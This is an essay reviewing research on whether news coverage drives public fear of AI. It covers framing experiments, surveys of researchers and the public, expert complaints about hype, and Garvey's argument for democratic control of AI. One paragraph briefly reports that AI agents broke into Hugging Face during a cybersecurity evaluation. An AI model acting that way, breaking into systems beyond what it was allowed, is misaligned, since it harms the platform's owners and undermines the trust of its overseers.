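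The review's best causal evidence comes from an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues ran in 2021 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. People who read about AI as technological progress were more supportive of AI-related policies, and people who read about its risks were less supportive. So framing can change opinions in either direction, at least for a while. Since most of the AI coverage that researchers have measured was more positive than negative, news may have reassured more people than it frightened.

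The surveys in the review don't show a simple link between news and fear either. In a 2024 American survey, Nah and colleagues linked AI news to both trust and fear, and a large international comparison found that people who often follow science news trust AI more. (The review's short summaries need some caution. For example, it names three newspapers as the source of Chuan and colleagues' articles, when there were five.)

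*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a newer experiment that used positive and negative news articles about robots working alongside people in factories. Readers clearly noticed the difference and rated the positive articles more favorably, especially in their emotional response. But people can recognize that an article is negative without becoming more negative about robots.

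Another reason to doubt that the media are to blame for the public's worries about AI is that AI researchers, who know the technology better than most people, share many of them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers, and compares their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

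The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and only about 5% of those invited completed the survey. Researchers also read newspapers, so the media could have influenced both groups. But an expert who dismisses the public's main worries as a product of the media would also have to dismiss those of many colleagues.

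Fear of extinction is easier to blame on the media, since only about 3% of the researchers named it as their greatest worry. But journalists may not be its original source. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can amplify awareness of existential risks. Experts who blame the press for this fear may therefore be blaming it for quoting other experts. The paper also notes that most people worry more about tangible problems such as losing jobs.

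By 2026, the public also had real incidents to worry about. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR described the incident in August. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Most people would have heard about such events through the news, but that doesn't mean the news created the problem.

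### Do experts withdraw?

*Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a pilot study by Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick (2020), is the closest look at experts who complain about coverage. (Gabrielle Samuel is not the Samuel who studied headlines.) In 2019, they interviewed 18 university researchers in Britain and Canada who used AI to study the health of populations. They had planned to ask about research ethics, but the interviewees were keen to talk about how the public sees AI. Nine of the ten in Britain and four of the eight in Canada discussed exaggeration in public portrayals of AI. One said that reporters write about AI as though it were "from the films".

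Interviewees objected to inflated promises just as much as to scary stories, and some blamed companies and other researchers for those promises. One thought the reporting on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made it sound like the best AI in the world when it was a very limited system.

To check these impressions, Gabrielle Samuel and colleagues read 90 British and Canadian newspaper articles about AI in health from 2018 and 2019. They rated 78 as positive, eight as balanced and four as negative. An article counted as positive if it described benefits with little or no mention of problems. The interviewees were right about the hype, but threatening stories were much rarer than they had suggested, at least in health news. Samuel and colleagues think the interviewees were probably thinking of AI coverage in general.

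The study doesn't show anyone withdrawing from public debate. Some interviewees, particularly in Britain, thought bad news stories made health professionals afraid to use AI. Many of the British interviewees wanted better communication in response. One wanted more engagement with the public so that people would understand the benefits of letting researchers use their data. Three others were less hopeful that explaining more would help.

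The study was also unlikely to find researchers who had given up on talking to outsiders. Only ten of the 58 suitable researchers the team identified in Britain took part, and anyone who had given up would probably have turned down the interview.

It does show that communication can be one-way. Social scientists call the thinking behind this the "deficit model", the assumption that people distrust a technology because they don't know enough about it and will accept it once someone explains it. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, found that AI researchers tend to think this way. The researchers also wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which roughly means in how people use a technology rather than in what researchers develop.

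The researchers' written answers show the same pattern. When asked for their greatest worry about AI, 5.4% mentioned the public's poor understanding of it, while only 0.1%, a handful of people, mentioned a lack of public involvement.

Politicians can make the same assumption. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that a "fearful public" had in the past failed to grasp the potential of scientific innovation. His solution was to "inspire confidence". Kyle didn't blame the media in that statement, but he treated fear as something for the government to overcome rather than a possible reason to change its plans.

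So experts probably don't stop talking to the public, but the withdrawal claim is closer to the truth if it means that they stop listening. An expert who lectures every week to correct myths about killer robots is very active in public, but the audience has no influence over the technology.

It is unclear whether blaming the media leads experts to behave like this. A researcher might accept the deficit model simply because AI is complicated. Testing the link would require asking experts what they think of AI coverage, then tracking how often they speak to journalists, attend public meetings and change their plans because of what they hear.

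### Garvey's case for democratic control

Garvey argues that when experts dismiss public concern about AI as a product of the media, they can make decisions without involving the people who are worried.

In his dissertation, Garvey argues that keeping the public out of decisions about AI is dangerous because AI's risks come from the way a small group makes those decisions. Companies, funders and technical experts choose what to build, and a minority stands to profit while most people bear the risk. In his words, "one person's risk is another's profit". The people with the strongest reasons to object are therefore left out.

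Garvey's argument is more convincing the more a risk depends on who makes the decisions. It works well for surveillance, where the buyer of a system benefits and the people it watches don't. It works less well for an AI system that behaves in a way nobody expected, which could do harm even if the public had approved it. But somebody still decides how much to test such a system and how quickly to release it, so the argument partly applies there too.

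He also wants people to discuss more risks than extinction. The dissertation lists seven kinds: military, political, economic, social, environmental, psycho-physiological and existential. An earlier outline had "spiritual" in place of "existential", and in that outline Garvey gave examples of the first four:

- **Military:** autonomous weapons, and an arms race between countries that build them.
- **Political:** tools for manipulating voters, such as messages aimed at the people most susceptible to them.
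- **Economic:** job losses, for which he cites estimates ranging from 9% of jobs in wealthy countries to 47% in the United States.
- **Social:** discrimination, when a system learns from biased data and is then used in criminal sentencing, for example.

Garvey thinks the usual debate hides these problems. People who expect a utopia see no risk and no need to act, while those who expect extinction tend to think it can't be prevented. Listing the risks separately lets people ask who benefits from each one and who is in danger.

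Garvey's solution is political democratization, which he contrasts in the Stanford HAI interview with the "economic democratization" that technology companies offer. A company that lets everyone use its chatbot for free has democratized AI in the economic sense, but its executives still decide what the chatbot does and what data it learns from.

The word causes the same confusion in health care. Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler (2022), in *"Democratizing" artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare*, analyzed 35 documents and found four meanings. Some writers wanted AI to make medicine itself more democratic, for example by giving patients their own data. A second group wanted more people to be able to build and use AI, and a third wanted wider access to and oversight of the data behind it. Only the fourth group wanted democratic governance of AI, which is what Garvey means. Most of the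 proposals treated patients mainly as consumers.

### Intelligent Trial and Error

Garvey uses a framework called Intelligent Trial and Error, from his doctoral adviser Ned Woodhouse, to judge how democratically a technology is controlled. Woodhouse had studied technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering and asked why the disasters people feared had mostly not happened.

The framework has five strategies: public deliberation, democratic decision making, prudence, preparation for learning from experience, and appropriate expertise. Each has four questions, and Garvey proposes scoring every answer from one to five and adding up the points to get a grade out of 100. (The lowest possible grade is 20, so a technology that fails on every question still gets 20%.)

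The questions about deliberation are whether it started early in development, covers as many different concerns as feasible, involves well-informed participants, and includes deep, repeated discussions. Garvey says people have deliberated a lot about AI's risks. They debated automation in the 1950s and 1960s, and a major computing conference in 1984 had panels on AI's effects on society. But he says people forgot these discussions each time enthusiasm for AI collapsed, whereas concern about nuclear power was more constant and influenced the industry.

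Garvey's example of what goes wrong is an AI company that trains a model on people's data without their consent. He prefers to say that the company made the decision with no representatives of the public present to defend people's privacy, because calling it an ethical problem doesn't explain how to solve it.

Suppose a company wants to train a diagnostic system on a hospital's X-rays. Under the deficit model, it would collect the images and then publish a leaflet to reassure worried patients. Under Garvey's approach, patients' representatives would join the discussion before the company received any images. They would need independent advice on whether someone could identify a patient from an X-ray, and enough authority to insist on consent or refuse the deal. They would also meet again if the company later wanted to sell the system to an insurer, because patients who agreed to help doctors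 might object to helping insurers.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey suggests that many AI researchers would side with the patients. Only about a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among university researchers, 47% thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of industry researchers and 37% of the British public, though a quarter of the public didn't know.

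This supports Garvey's view that the structure of decisions matters, but it makes Terminator Syndrome look less important. Most researchers in the survey also thought industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. If researchers can't stop practices they object to, taking the public's concerns more seriously wouldn't give the public much control.

Garvey's 2018 list of barriers to democratizing AI includes secretive, top-down decisions in companies and the military, the speed of development, conflicts of interest when an industry governs itself, and a debate that leaves people only "for" or "against" AI. It doesn't include the belief that the media cause public concern. That belief may help experts justify keeping the public out, but a company could keep its meetings closed even if nobody there held it.

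### Does the *Terminator* help or harm public debate?

The experts Garvey criticizes dislike *Terminator* imagery because they think it makes people worry too much. Garvey dislikes it too, but because he thinks it makes people worry about too few things and see AI's future as inevitable. He traces the narrow focus on extinction largely to the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings in 2014, which other prominent people soon repeated.

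Garvey complains that images of killer robots narrow the whole debate about AI, but this weakens his case against blaming the media for public fear. If the images are powerful enough to do that, they are probably powerful enough to frighten some people. Garvey can still argue that experts shouldn't ignore a concern just because a film helped to spread it. Someone who first worried about autonomous weapons after watching *The Terminator* may have good reasons to oppose them.

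Goode is more positive about frightening stories. He values evocative stories as a way into the debate and thinks knowledge alone isn't enough to get people involved. On this view, removing all mention of killer robots from the news might make articles more accurate but reduce the number of people who read them.

Goode also thinks that stories about superintelligent machines distract from questions about who owns AI, who controls it and who gets hurt, because they treat humanity as one group with one fate. He would like to use the stories' appeal to raise those questions, for example by asking *which* humans would thrive in the future they describe. He doesn't test whether this works, so his argument is a reason not to assume that sensational coverage keeps people out of decisions about AI, but it isn't evidence that such coverage gets them involved.

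He does describe one use of the films that closely fits Garvey's worry. In more sober articles, writers sometimes use "Skynet", the name of the films' AI system, to deride people they accuse of believing science fiction. A person who asks about autonomous weapons and gets a joke about Skynet in reply learns that experts don't take the question seriously.

Fear could also discourage people from using AI without keeping them out of politics. Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref (2026) propose in *The guarded engagement loop* that people who see AI as risky give a chatbot less information and stop after one poor answer, so they get worse results and trust it even less. The model is untested, and "engagement" in it means using AI tools. Someone who refuses to tell a chatbot about an illness might still be eager to attend a public meeting on medical data.

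British opinion is at least consistent with this. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports a survey of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 41% said that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. TechRound, apparently describing the same survey, adds that 52% wanted public involvement before AI enters public services, while only 20% would leave the decision to technical specialists. The 41% and the 52% could be entirely different people, since they add up to less than 100%. Still, widespread fear of AI doesn't stop a large part of the public from wanting a say.

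### Would more participation lead to better decisions?

Garvey believes that democratic decisions are more intelligent overall than the alternatives, and cites the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that a group's combined judgment can be better than that of most of its members. But this depends on people making different mistakes. If 100 people estimate a risk and each is wrong by about 10 percentage points in a random direction, their average will typically be wrong by only about one point, because most of the errors cancel out. If a misleading article they have all read adds five points to every estimate, the average will be about five points too high, however many people take part.

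Whether the media misled the public matters for Garvey's own proposal. If they misled most people in the same direction, letting more people vote on AI would not correct the mistake. Garvey's best reply is that participants in Intelligent Trial and Error, unlike respondents to a quick poll, are supposed to be well informed, have different concerns and meet repeatedly, which gives them a chance to notice a shared error.

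The history behind the framework is only weak evidence that this works. Garvey says that Woodhouse looked at cases that went right and asked why. But we would also need to know how often technologies went wrong despite the same strategies, and how often they turned out fine without them. Garvey also accepts that decisions without a hierarchy can be slow. That is a serious drawback if a delayed system would have saved lives.

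The case for public participation is stronger when a decision depends partly on what people want. Engineers may know better than patients how likely a data leak is, but not how much privacy those patients would give up for a faster diagnosis. The public has information that experts lack about such decisions, even if some of its fears came from a film.
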